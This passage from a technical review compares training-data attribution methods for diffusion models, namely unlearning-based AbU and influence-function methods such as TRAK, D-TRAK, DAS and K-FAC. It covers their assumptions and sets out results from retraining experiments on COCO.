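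Wang and colleagues regard measuring the loss directly as an advantage over influence functions because it avoids the linear approximation. The direct measurement is a more accurate value for the effect of the query on the photograph, but the goal is to find the effect of the photograph on the query. In this example, the cruder linear score ranks the photographs correctly and the direct measurement does not. Whether AbU's step on the COCO generator is small enough for the linear approximation to hold depends on curvatures that nobody has measured for the 118,287 photographs. A partial check would be to halve the step and see whether the ranking stays the same, since every score would halve in the linear range.

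### What the derivation assumes

The link between AbU and the removal of a photograph rests on six assumptions.

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so the slope of the training loss is zero at $\theta_0$, but developers usually stop training before that point. The leftover slope would then move the weights during any further training, whether or not the model forgets anything. AbU leaves this slope out, which is probably for the best, because the change in the weights then comes from the query alone. Incomplete convergence is a bigger problem for the influence formula. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives a version for unconverged models that has an extra term, which depends on how far the weights would move if training on the full dataset continued. Existing methods ignore this term.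 *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through every step of training, doesn't need convergence. However, it needs the whole training run instead of just the finished model.

AbU approximates the training loss near $\theta_0$ as a quadratic bowl, and the approximation becomes less accurate the further the weights move. This is a greater concern for customised models, where AbU takes 100 steps, than for the COCO generator, where it takes one. The real loss surface may not be a bowl even at $\theta_0$, because a large network can have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the plain influence formula is undefined in that case.

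The Fisher matrix can stand in for the Hessian, and it avoids part of that problem because it has no downward curvature. The two matrices match when a model trains on the negative logarithm of the data's probability. Diffusion models train on a bound on that quantity instead, so Wang and colleagues describe the Fisher matrix as a Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian. The Hessian of an image's loss has one part from the curvature of the error measure and another from the curvature of the network, multiplied by its prediction error. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first part. The omitted part averages out if the network's errors are pure noise, but not if its predictions are consistently wrong in some direction. AbU's diagonal form discards more, and the better retraining results of AbU+ suggest that this reduces accuracy somewhat.

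The exact curvature of AbU's objective is $NF-B_{\hat z}$, but the method drops the query's own curvature, $B_{\hat z}$, because $N$ is large. This is reasonable on average but may fail for weights that the training set hardly uses. If a weight's Fisher entry is $10^{-6}$, then $N$ times that entry is only about 0.12 on the COCO set, and a query curvature of 1 would outweigh it. The objective would then curve downwards along that weight, so the Newton step would have no minimum to move towards. The update also moves weights with small Fisher entries the furthest. Influence-function methods usually limit such moves with damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal.

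The same procedure can "remove" an image the model never trained on, such as the generated bus. For a real training photograph, the term $-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ cancels one term of the total training loss and leaves ordinary training on the other images. The generated bus has no term in that loss to cancel, and Wang and colleagues call it a "negative" datapoint. This does no harm when the step is tiny, because adding an image and subtracting it then change the weights, and therefore every loss, by equal and opposite amounts. A finite step breaks this symmetry. In the two-weight example, training on the query would lower the loss on $b$ by 0.92 but raise the loss on $a$ by 0.75, although forgetting the query raises both.

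Under the linear formula, the effect of removing a set of images is the sum of their individual scores. Losses measured after a finite step don't add up this way, and Wang and colleagues say that their method is not additive. They therefore reject a test that needs less compute but relies on sums of scores, and retrain models instead. But choosing the top $K$ images by individual score still assumes that those images are influential together.

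### Adjusting a trained model and retraining from scratch

Influence functions and AbU both start from the finished weights $\theta_0$ and estimate how a nearby model would behave. Retraining without a photograph starts from random weights, from which a neural network could reach many good solutions. Bae and colleagues call the first a warm start and the second a cold start. When the loss has a single minimum, as in regularised logistic regression, both lead to the same solution. In a neural network they can lead to solutions that are far apart, even if every formula is accurate.

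To find out how much this matters, Bae and colleagues trained networks on several tasks and repeated the training 20 times for each, leaving out a different random example each time. They split the disagreement between influence functions and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- the difference between a warm start and a cold start;
- the effect of damping, which keeps the weights close to $\theta_0$;
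- the effect of stopping training before convergence;
- the error from treating the response to removal as linear;
- the error from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

For logistic regression, all five sources of disagreement were small. For neural networks, the start, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the disagreement, and in a small language model early stopping contributed the most. The linear approximation added comparatively little error for single examples, but its error rose sharply with the share of data removed, so it may be less accurate in tests that remove hundreds or thousands of photographs.

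They also compared influence estimates with measured changes in test loss for five networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from $\theta_0$ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
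| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions were almost useless for predicting the results of retraining, yet they predicted the last column well. PBRF stands for the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta_0)-\frac{1}{N}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

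The term $D_i$ penalises any change in the network's prediction on training example $i$. For a squared-error loss, it is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The last term is the damping. The PBRF thus describes a more local change than retraining does, namely how the model would change if it had to do worse on $z$ while keeping its other predictions as they are.

AbU's objective has almost the same form. Putting the query in place of $z$, replacing the sum of the $D_i$ with its quadratic approximation, dropping the damping and multiplying by $N$ gives AbU's objective with a Gauss-Newton curvature matrix. Bae and colleagues did not test unlearning or diffusion models, but the similarity suggests that AbU also answers the local question, and that theory alone gives little reason to expect its ranking to match the one from retraining from scratch.

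Later work on large models accepts this limit. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It checked its estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining, and left open how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training. Wei and colleagues go further, arguing that someone who has only the finished model can measure how sensitive it is to an example but not how much the example contributed during training. Their reference test continues training from the finished weights with and without the example, and averages the difference over 100 random orderings of the data. Simple products of gradients matched this test well at first but became less accurate as the extra training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched the test as closely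 as gradient products did at their best. Agreement was much lower for image and text data than for tables of numbers. AbU also uses only the finished model, so its scores are most naturally read as measures of sensitivity.

Diffusion models may be an easier case than the table suggests, for two reasons. Because of seed consistency, a cold start may change their outputs less than it changes those of Bae and colleagues' classifiers. Also, removing one random example has a tiny effect, which differences between training runs can easily hide. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each trained model as a random draw and ask how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of possible models. They prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs for long enough, even if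 the loss has many minima. This justifies the formula in deep learning better than its original derivation did. But unrolled differentiation still tends to work better in experiments, and *MAGIC* (2025), which computes the effect of an example exactly by differentiating through training, notes that the usual closed-form approximations are not guaranteed to be correct for losses with many minima.

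### Tests of the reversal

The comparison with retraining leaves a separate question open. Do the two directions agree when someone measures both by actual training, with no formula in between? Ko and colleagues call the claim that they do the mirrored influence hypothesis. For a group of training examples $D_i$ and a set of test examples $T$, they define the influence of the training group on the test set as

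$$\mathcal{L}(T,\mathcal{A}(D))-\mathcal{L}(T,\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_i))$$

and the influence in the opposite direction as

$$\mathcal{L}(D_i,\mathcal{A}(D\cup T))-\mathcal{L}(D_i,\mathcal{A}(D))$$

One quantity comes from training without the group, and the other comes from adding the test set to the training data. Both are negative when training on either set improves the model on the other.

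Ko and colleagues' cleanest test used logistic regression, where training has a single solution and hardly any randomness. They compared individual training images with each of the ten test images that had the highest loss. The Pearson correlation between the two directions was 0.998 on handwritten digits, 0.994 on pictures of clothing and 0.967 on CIFAR-10. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.90, 0.73 and 0.81, which they explain by the many images with almost equal influence, whose order is easily disturbed. Attribution is mostly concerned with the few most influential images, where such near-ties should matter less.

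For a neural network, the effect of one image was smaller than the difference between two training runs, and averaging out this noise would have taken too many runs. Ko and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network on about 1,000 images in 30 groups. They mislabeled some of the images, from none in one group to all in another. The Pearson correlations were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.86 on the same three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell to 0.69 with only 50 test images and to 0.75 when 20% of the labels were wrong instead of half.

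This design makes it easy for the two directions to agree. Training on wrong labels worsens the model's performance on a clean test set, and training on the clean test set worsens its fit to the wrong labels, so both directions rank the groups by label quality. Two correctly captioned photographs of buses don't differ in label quality. The experiment shows that the reversal can hold in a neural network when the effects are large, but it provides little evidence about whether the reversal ranks thousands of similar photographs correctly. Ko and colleagues have no theory for such large changes and leave that to future work.

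Forward-INF, the method Ko and colleagues built on the hypothesis, replaces the retraining with a few steps of gradient ascent on the test example and then scores the training examples as AbU does. In the experiment with 30 groups, its scores correlated at 0.91 or better with the effect of actually adding the test set and retraining. The hypothesis concerns adding the test example, and ascent changes the model in the opposite direction. Ko and colleagues prefer ascent because a well-trained model already has small gradients on familiar data, so further training on the example would hardly change any loss. In their experiments, ascent and descent worked about equally well.

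Another experiment used Forward-INF to find leaked data, meaning test images secretly included in the training set. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it ranked the leaked copy first every time, while influence functions at their best setting did so for 45% of the images and TracIn for 6%. It took about 0.3 minutes per image, and the other methods took 10 minutes or more. In the test on Stable Diffusion, the fine-tuning image still came first when the pool of candidates was enlarged from about a hundred to 20,000. But a leaked image and its source are the same image, so finding it doesn't show that two different images influence each other equally.

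Isonuma and Titov ran both directions on language models and compared each with retraining. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, UnTrac unlearns a training dataset and measures the loss on the test set, while UnTrac-Inv does the reverse. For the larger experiment they trained a model of 125 million parameters on eight collections of text, such as Wikipedia and a corpus of books, then retrained it without each collection in turn. They used three test sets, containing toxic language, gender-biased sentences and false answers to questions. The table gives the correlation of each method with retraining:

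| Test set | Sizes of the text collections | Unlearn the training data | Unlearn the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Equal | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Biased sentences | Equal | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| False answers | Equal | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Toxic language | Different | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Biased sentences | Different | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| False answers | Different | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Each direction is more accurate in three of the six cases, so reversing the roles did not reduce accuracy overall. In a smaller experiment, Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on two mixtures of four invented tasks, and the mirrored direction came closer to the retraining values than the direct one in both. But the correlations in the table are modest. Because eight collections are too few for a significant result, they split each test set into parts and averaged the correlations. They had also chosen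 their settings using the toxic-language test.

The choice of settings involves the same tension as the two-weight example. To first order, the two directions give the same result if the model takes one step on a single batch containing all the examples. In practice, neither method tracked retraining well after only one step. With more steps, the direct method improved and remained stable. The mirrored method improved for the first few passes over the test set and then got worse, and with a batch of one example it performed poorly throughout. Isonuma and Titov conclude that it works only with large batches and few steps. Plain gradient ascent failed in both directions, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.10 on toxic language. The Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, reached 0.42 and 0.38. Rescaling by the Fisher matrix plays a similar role in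 AbU.

### Correlation and causation

All of this evidence is correlational. Serrà and colleagues, who use mirrored unlearning in their own method, state that it does not establish a causal relation from a training image to the generated one. The AbU score is calculated from the original weights, the altered weights and the photograph, without checking whether the photograph was in the training set. Suppose the developers held back a photograph of a bus from training. When the model forgets a generated bus, it will probably get worse at this photograph too, because it uses many of the same weights for both. The photograph could then score as high as any in the training set, although it had no influence on the generated picture.

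Restricting the ranking to real training photographs removes this error but not its cause. A high score means that the model represents the photograph and the query in overlapping ways. The model may have learned about buses from this photograph, or it may have learned about them from hundreds of others and would represent this one equally well without having seen it. The way to tell these cases apart is to train a new model without the chosen photographs.

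## How do influence-function methods differ?

Influence-function methods evaluate the formula directly, without changing the generator's weights. They multiply the query's gradient, the inverse of a curvature matrix and the gradient of a training image. For a diffusion model, the curvature matrix is too large to compute in full, and each gradient comes from a loss averaged over a thousand timesteps and many draws of noise. The methods differ in how they reduce this computation and in which quantity they differentiate.

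### TRAK

Most of these methods build on TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel), an algorithm that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) described in *TRAK* and tested on classifiers and language models. In logistic regression, a single Newton step gives a good estimate of how a prediction changes when one example is left out of training. Close to a neural network's trained weights, its output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights, so TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation. It then applies the logistic regression estimate, using each example's gradient in place of its input data.

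For a diffusion model, the output of interest is usually the denoising loss. TRAK computes the gradient of this loss for every training image, typically with one draw of noise at each of 10 or 100 evenly spaced timesteps, and averages the results. Storing these gradients in full is impractical, since a CIFAR-10 generator with 35.7 million weights and 50,000 training images would require about 1.8 trillion numbers.

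TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a matrix $P$ of random numbers, with one row per weight and $k$ columns:

$$\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

Each of the $k$ numbers in $\phi(z)$ is a random weighted sum of all the gradient's entries. Diffusion experiments use a $k$ of 4,096 or 32,768. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this kind of random projection approximately preserves dot products with high probability. With $k=32{,}768$, the CIFAR-10 gradients shrink to about 1.6 billion numbers in total.

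Stacking the projected gradients of all $N$ training images as rows gives a matrix $\Phi$. The product $\Phi^\top\Phi$ adds up each projected gradient multiplied by itself, so it is essentially $N$ times the Fisher matrix in the smaller space, and it is small enough to invert. The score of training image $z_i$ is then

$$\tau(\hat z,z_i)=\phi(\hat z)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi(z_i)$$

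*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) includes the damping term $\lambda I$ in its version for diffusion models. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that are common among the training gradients, so two images of buses score highly together only if their gradients share something that most other photographs' gradients lack.

The original TRAK algorithm also averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, because separate training runs produce different networks. It then sets small scores to zero, assuming that each output depends on only a few examples. That assumption is doubtful for generators whose pictures depend on properties of the whole training set. Diffusion versions often skip the averaging and use only the finished model, though Wang and colleagues used 20 models for TRAK on COCO.

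*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out the error from each of these shortcuts. The linear approximation and the projection can both distort the scores considerably, and the scores do not preserve the exact ranking. But examples with a much larger true influence still get much larger scores, which is encouraging for a user who reads only the top of the list. The setting differs from that of the bus generator, though. The theory considers large influence when the query is itself a training example, and small influence when the query is unrelated to the training data. The main theorems also assume fewer weights than training examples, while the CIFAR-10 generator has about 700 times as many weights as images.

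### Journey-TRAK and single timesteps

Georgiev and colleagues score training images at each step with Journey-TRAK, their adaptation of TRAK to diffusion models. The score at step $t$ measures a training image's effect on the range of final images still possible from the half-finished picture. Each gradient goes through a single step, so it takes only one backward pass. Features of the picture tend to form within a short run of steps, so Journey-TRAK can connect training images to a particular feature.

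One example is a generated horse. The generation steps count down from 1,000, and between steps 650 and 500 a classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished picture would show a horse rose rapidly. Around step 575, horses began to appear among the training images with the highest scores. By step 500 the picture was almost certain to show a horse, and horses then began to appear among the images with the most negative scores too.

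A score for one denoising step may not describe the finished picture. Wang and colleagues computed Journey-TRAK's scores only at $t=400$ in their retraining test, and they suspect that the method misses training photographs whose effect appears at other noise levels.

### D-TRAK and the wrong loss

Park and colleagues also introduced the usual test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They train models on 100 random halves of the training set and record each model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the images in that model's half. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so 100% would mean a perfect ordering. Wang and colleagues reject this additive test for AbU, but it suits influence functions.

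Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found by chance that TRAK works better with a loss that makes no sense. Their method, D-TRAK, replaces the denoising loss with the squared size of the network's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{square}}(z,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The true noise has dropped out of the comparison, so this quantity doesn't depend on whether the network's prediction is right. Training never tries to make it small. The table shows how well gradients of different quantities predicted changes in the ordinary denoising loss. The model was trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, and the queries were generated images:

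| Quantity that supplies the gradients | LDS |
|---|---|
| Denoising loss (TRAK) | 12.05% |
| Denoising loss, weighted to bound the likelihood | 3.83% |
| Squared size of the output (D-TRAK) | 22.62% |
| Average of the output's entries | 20.82% |
| Largest entry of the output, ignoring sign | 8.11% |

The gradient of the denoising loss is thus a poor predictor of changes in the denoising loss. Even the plain average of the output's entries does much better. Writing out the two main gradients shows where they differ:

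$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\right],\qquad\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{square}}=\mathbb{E}\left[2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\right]$$

The gradients used by TRAK and D-TRAK both contain $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, a table of how each output value changes with each weight. TRAK's gradient, taken from the denoising loss, combines the rows of this table in proportion to the prediction error, which is small in a well-trained model. D-TRAK combines them in proportion to the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's gradient therefore keeps more of the information in the table. Consistent with this, D-TRAK worked best on the final version of the model, while TRAK did better on earlier versions saved during training, when the errors were presumably larger.

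The predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ and the true noise $\epsilon$ can also be mixed by using $\eta\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\epsilon$ in place of the prediction error. Setting $\eta=0.5$ reproduces TRAK and gave the lowest LDS. The LDS rose as $\eta$ increased towards 1, which is D-TRAK, and also as $\eta$ fell towards 0, where only the true noise weights the table.

Zheng and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory theory for this. Park and colleagues had seen something similar in classifiers, where the gradient of the log-odds of the correct class predicted changes in the loss better than the gradient of the loss itself.

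### DAS: comparing the predictions themselves

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, offer an explanation and a new method, DAS. In their view, the denoising loss is the wrong thing to follow. It measures the distance from the model's prediction to the true noise, and removing a training image can move the prediction a long way without changing that distance. Suppose the output has only two values and the true noise is $(1,1)$:

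| Prediction before removal | Prediction after removal | Change in denoising loss | Change in squared size | Squared distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,1)$ | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| $(1,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The denoising loss reflects neither change, and the squared size reflects only the first. On this account, D-TRAK works because it removes the true noise from the comparison, but it falls short because it reduces the output for a whole image to a single number.

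DAS aims at the last column, the squared distance between the noise predictions of the original model and a model trained without image $i$. To estimate it without retraining, Lin and colleagues treat the noise prediction as linear in the weights and use one Newton step to estimate how far the weights would move. At timestep $t$ this gives

$$\tau_t(\hat z,z_i)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\lVert\frac{g_t(\hat z)\,[G_t^\top G_t]^{-1}g_t(z_i)\,r_t^{(i)}}{1-g_t(z_i)^\top[G_t^\top G_t]^{-1}g_t(z_i)}\right\rVert^2$$

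where $g_t$ is the gradient of the noise prediction instead of the loss, $G_t$ stacks these gradients for the training set, and $r_t^{(i)}$ is the model's error on training image $i$. An image that the model already predicts perfectly has no error, so removing it would not move the weights. The denominator raises the score of an image that largely determines its own fit. TRAK leaves out this correction because Park and colleagues found that it made little difference.

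Computing the formula at every timestep would take too long, so Lin and colleagues also describe a version that averages gradients and errors over timesteps, after rescaling them so that the timesteps with the largest gradients don't dominate. To reduce computation further, they propose using only part of the network, or scoring only the 1,000 training images most similar to the query in CLIP's feature space. With the second shortcut, an influential image that looks different from the query would never receive a score.

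To support its argument, the DAS paper compares 60 generated images with the versions produced after retraining the model without 1,000 random training images. The distance between the old and new images correlated at 0.485 with the change in noise predictions, but only 0.257 with the change in loss. On the two-class data, DAS reached an LDS of 30.68%, compared with 25.67% for D-TRAK, both with $k=32{,}768$.

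This explains why the loss may be a poor measure of change in a picture, but it doesn't fully solve the D-TRAK puzzle. The LDS in these tests measures changes in the denoising loss itself, so the loss's own gradient ought to predict them well even if the loss is a poor target. The mixtures are also hard to explain this way, because at $\eta=0$ the formula still contains the true noise but not the squared size, yet the results are better than TRAK's. DAS is also limited because its score is a squared length and can't be negative. It estimates how much a training image changed the prediction, but not whether the image made the query more or less likely.

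### K-FAC influence: a different curvature matrix

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, keep the proper loss and change the curvature matrix. They distinguish two approximations to the Hessian:

$$G_{\text{loss}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}^\top\right],\qquad G_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}\left[2\,(\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta\right]$$

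TRAK and D-TRAK use the first matrix, which equals the Hessian only if the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the weights. The second matrix equals the Hessian if the network's output is linear in the weights, which is a milder condition. However, it is harder to compute because the output for even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with its own gradient. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid computing all these gradients by drawing artificial noise targets from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. They then estimate the second matrix by averaging the outer products of the resulting loss gradients.

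They store this matrix in the EK-FAC form that AbU+ also uses, so they don't need random projection. They compress the full gradients, which take up a lot of space, by storing each number with less precision. One pass through the training gradients then serves a whole batch of queries.

This work suggests another partial explanation of D-TRAK. The true noise doesn't appear in $G_{\text{model}}$, so replacing it with zero would leave that matrix unchanged, whereas in TRAK the replacement changes both the gradients and the curvature matrix. Some of D-TRAK's advantage may therefore come from compensating for a poor curvature estimate. Consistent with this, when Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted changes in the loss, K-FAC influence with the ordinary loss had a higher LDS than TRAK and D-TRAK in every setting they tried.

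Better curvature estimates don't remove all of these oddities. The training loss's gradient still predicted changes in the likelihood bound better than the bound's own gradient did. The gradient of the loss at a noisier timestep also often predicted changes in the loss at a less noisy timestep better than that timestep's own gradient did. Nobody has yet given one explanation for all these cases.

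K-FAC influence is also less sensitive to the damping $\lambda$ than TRAK and D-TRAK, which often fail completely if $\lambda$ is too small. Finding a good value for those two methods means retraining many models to measure the LDS. For K-FAC influence, any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' method finds training images whose removal raises the loss on the query, but they acknowledge that it predicts the size of the change badly. It often predicts that removing a group of images would lower the loss, when in practice most removals raise it. They also found that, with enough training data, the probability of generating a given image hardly changed whichever half of the data they removed. An influence function then has very little change to predict, for much the same reason that separately trained generators turn the same noise into similar pictures.

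### Why the same change made AbU worse

Wang and colleagues tried D-TRAK's loss in AbU, and the results got worse. When 1,000 photographs were removed, the query's loss rose by $5.1\times10^{-3}$ instead of $6.7\times10^{-3}$, which halved AbU's advantage over removing random photographs. The regenerated pictures also stayed closer to the originals, although this difference almost disappeared when 4,000 were removed.

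The paper doesn't explain the result, but AbU relies on the loss in a way that TRAK does not. Raising the denoising loss makes the model worse at representing the bus picture. Raising the squared size of the model's noise predictions only makes them larger, which isn't the same as forgetting the picture. AbU then evaluates the loss on each training photograph, where a change in output size would not be clear evidence that the model represents the photograph worse. D-TRAK computes its scores using only the gradients of the squared size as descriptions of the images. Those gradients can be informative even if the squared size itself is meaningless.

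### The two families step by step

AbU and the TRAK family divide the work differently:

| Step | TRAK and D-TRAK | AbU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | The effect of removal on the weights, and the effect of the weights on the query | The query's loss, for the forgetting step only |
| Direct measurement | Gradients at the original weights | The loss on every training image after forgetting |
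| Computed in advance | The projected gradient of every training image, for each model used | The Fisher matrix and the original loss on every training image |
| Stored | $k$ numbers per image for each model | One number per image, plus the Fisher matrix |
| Repeated for each query | The query's gradient and one dot product per training image | The forgetting step and a new loss estimate for every training image |

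On the COCO generator, D-TRAK with $k=32{,}768$ stores about 3.9 billion numbers. TRAK with $k=4{,}096$ and 20 models stores about 9.7 billion and requires training the extra models first. AbU needs only 118,287 losses and the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which Wang and colleagues estimated from 591,435 sampled gradients, or five per photograph. But AbU takes more computation per query, because it runs the whole network many times on each photograph, while D-TRAK multiplies 32,768 pairs of numbers and adds the results.

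### The case for influence functions

A company that handles many attribution requests would have good reason to prefer influence functions. It computes the training gradients once, and each later query requires little more than one gradient and a search through stored vectors. The company can also estimate the effect of an artist's whole portfolio by summing the scores of its images, without further computation. And an influence function directly estimates the effect of the training image on the query, so there is no need to justify reversing their roles.

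The theoretical objections have weakened too, since the proof in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* doesn't need a loss with a single minimum. The paper focuses on the distribution of trained models, which also clarifies what TRAK's averaging over several models means, since an average over training runs is one way to describe such a distribution. But the proof covers the influence formula itself, not a random projection to 4,096 numbers, a rough curvature matrix or D-TRAK's substitute loss. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on language models, still lists flat or downward-curving losses and unfinished training as problems for the method.

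The main practical objection is the amount of initial computation and storage required. Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that computing and storing a gradient for every training image is resource-intensive, and that projecting the gradients reduces accuracy yet still leaves a prohibitive amount of computation for models with billions of weights.

### Newer kinds of diffusion model

Many influence-function methods were designed for networks that predict noise, and Serrà and colleagues note that this complicates their use on newer models. In EDM, for example, the network estimates the clean image, so D-TRAK's squared output would measure the size of the predicted image's pixel values, which depends on things like brightness. The output has a different meaning again in flow matching, where the network predicts a direction of movement from noise towards an image.

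*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) presents TID, a gradient-based method that applies to most kinds of diffusion model. These models all estimate some form of the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. TID defines influence as a local difference in the score and estimates it by comparing gradients. A second version, TIDE, learns to reproduce this comparison from the network's internal features. It needs no backward passes during attribution and stores a much shorter vector for each image than TID does.

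*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, also from 2026, starts from the ordinary influence formula but allows a training image's relevance to vary between the network's internal representations and, as in Journey-TRAK, over the course of denoising. TRAK, D-TRAK and AbU each report a single score per image, which averages over that variation.

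## Does the image disappear when the identified training images are removed?

AbU, the TRAK family and plain image matching can be compared by retraining the generator without the photographs each method selects, then measuring how much of the query image the new model can no longer reproduce. This is fairer than comparing their scores directly, which would mean little because the methods compute them so differently.

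Wang and colleagues ran this leave-K-out test on the COCO generator in 2024, for AbU and eleven competing methods. The prompts for the 110 query images came from COCO's validation set, which the generator had not trained on. For each query image, they removed 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs, so testing each method meant training 330 new models, which took 5,280 hours of processor time. All the COCO experiments together took around 77,000 hours. The retrained models generated each picture from start to finish. Georgiev and colleagues had earlier retrained models without the top-ranked images for 50 pictures, but they used the new models only between steps 400 and 300 of the generation.

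The table shows the results for random removal and five methods. DINO is an image network trained without labels, and its row shows the effect of removing the photographs whose features are closest to the query's. Wang and colleagues added AbU+ to the comparison in 2025, using the same queries. Each cell lists the results for 500, 1,000 and 4,000 removed photographs. Higher loss and pixel error and lower CLIP similarity indicate a larger effect.

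| Photographs chosen by | Rise in the query's loss (×10⁻³) | Pixel error of the regenerated image (×10⁻²) | CLIP similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3.51 / 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.09 / 4.07 / 4.05 | 0.786 / 0.785 / 0.785 |
| DINO | 4.76 / 5.60 / 8.06 | 4.51 / 5.29 / 5.88 | 0.741 / 0.710 / 0.627 |
| TRAK | 5.18 / 5.77 / 7.05 | 4.67 / 4.68 / 4.75 | 0.765 / 0.763 / 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 / 6.60 / 9.59 | 5.86 / 6.43 / 7.82 | 0.731 / 0.706 / 0.644 |
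| AbU | 5.57 / 6.75 / 9.78 | 5.07 / 5.69 / 6.07 | 0.735 / 0.700 / 0.636 |
| AbU+ | 5.83 / 7.13 / 10.70 | 5.64 / 6.20 / 7.54 | 0.715 / 0.683 / 0.580 |

In the 2024 test, removing the training images that AbU identified raised the query's loss slightly more than removing those D-TRAK identified, and D-TRAK was the next-best method. Removing the images that AbU+ identified raised the loss further. Measured by pixel error, removing D-TRAK's images changed the regenerated picture the most, however many images were removed in the test.

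The image can disappear to varying degrees, and the test sets no threshold at which it counts as gone. In one published example, the retrained model no longer produces the query's bus but still produces other buses. On average, the change is smaller. Removing the 500 photographs identified by AbU lowers the similarity to 0.735, compared with 0.786 when 500 are removed at random. Removing the 4,000 identified by AbU+ lowers it to 0.580.

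Removing photographs at random raises the loss by about 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 are removed, so the missing photographs can hardly be the cause. The original model probably fits its own output better than any newly trained model does. Only the rise beyond 3.5 reflects the choice of photographs. At $K=500$, that extra rise is about 2.1 for AbU, 1.9 for D-TRAK and 1.3 for DINO.

### How firm the ranking is

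AbU's lead over D-TRAK is too small to tell which method is better. At $K=500$ the difference in loss is 0.13, while each average has a standard error of 0.16. AbU+ leads D-TRAK by 0.39 at $K=500$ and by 1.11 at $K=4{,}000$. If the averages are independent, those leads are about 1.7 and 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. All the methods were tested on the same 110 queries, so a query-by-query comparison could be more precise, but it can't be done from the published averages.

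The choice of settings may also have helped AbU. Wang and colleagues picked the step size for each variant of AbU by its performance in each test, but for D-TRAK they used the projection size and damping that worked best in the D-TRAK paper. D-TRAK is sensitive to its damping, and the best value for the COCO generator could differ. The gap is narrow enough that tuning D-TRAK might have reversed the order.

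The methods' ranking also depends on the measure. At $K=4{,}000$, D-TRAK's pixel error is far above AbU's, although AbU leads on loss. AbU, D-TRAK and DINO score almost the same on CLIP similarity, and only AbU+ clearly differs. Each measure responds to different changes. Pixel error compares the two pictures point by point, so it is large if the bus has moved or changed colour, even when the picture still shows a bus on a freeway. CLIP similarity mostly reflects what the picture shows. The loss covers all noise levels instead of a single run of the generator, and Lin and colleagues found that it poorly predicts how much a picture changes after retraining. D-TRAK may be better at finding photographs that affect layout and colour, and AbU+ at finding those that affect content, but nobody has tested this.

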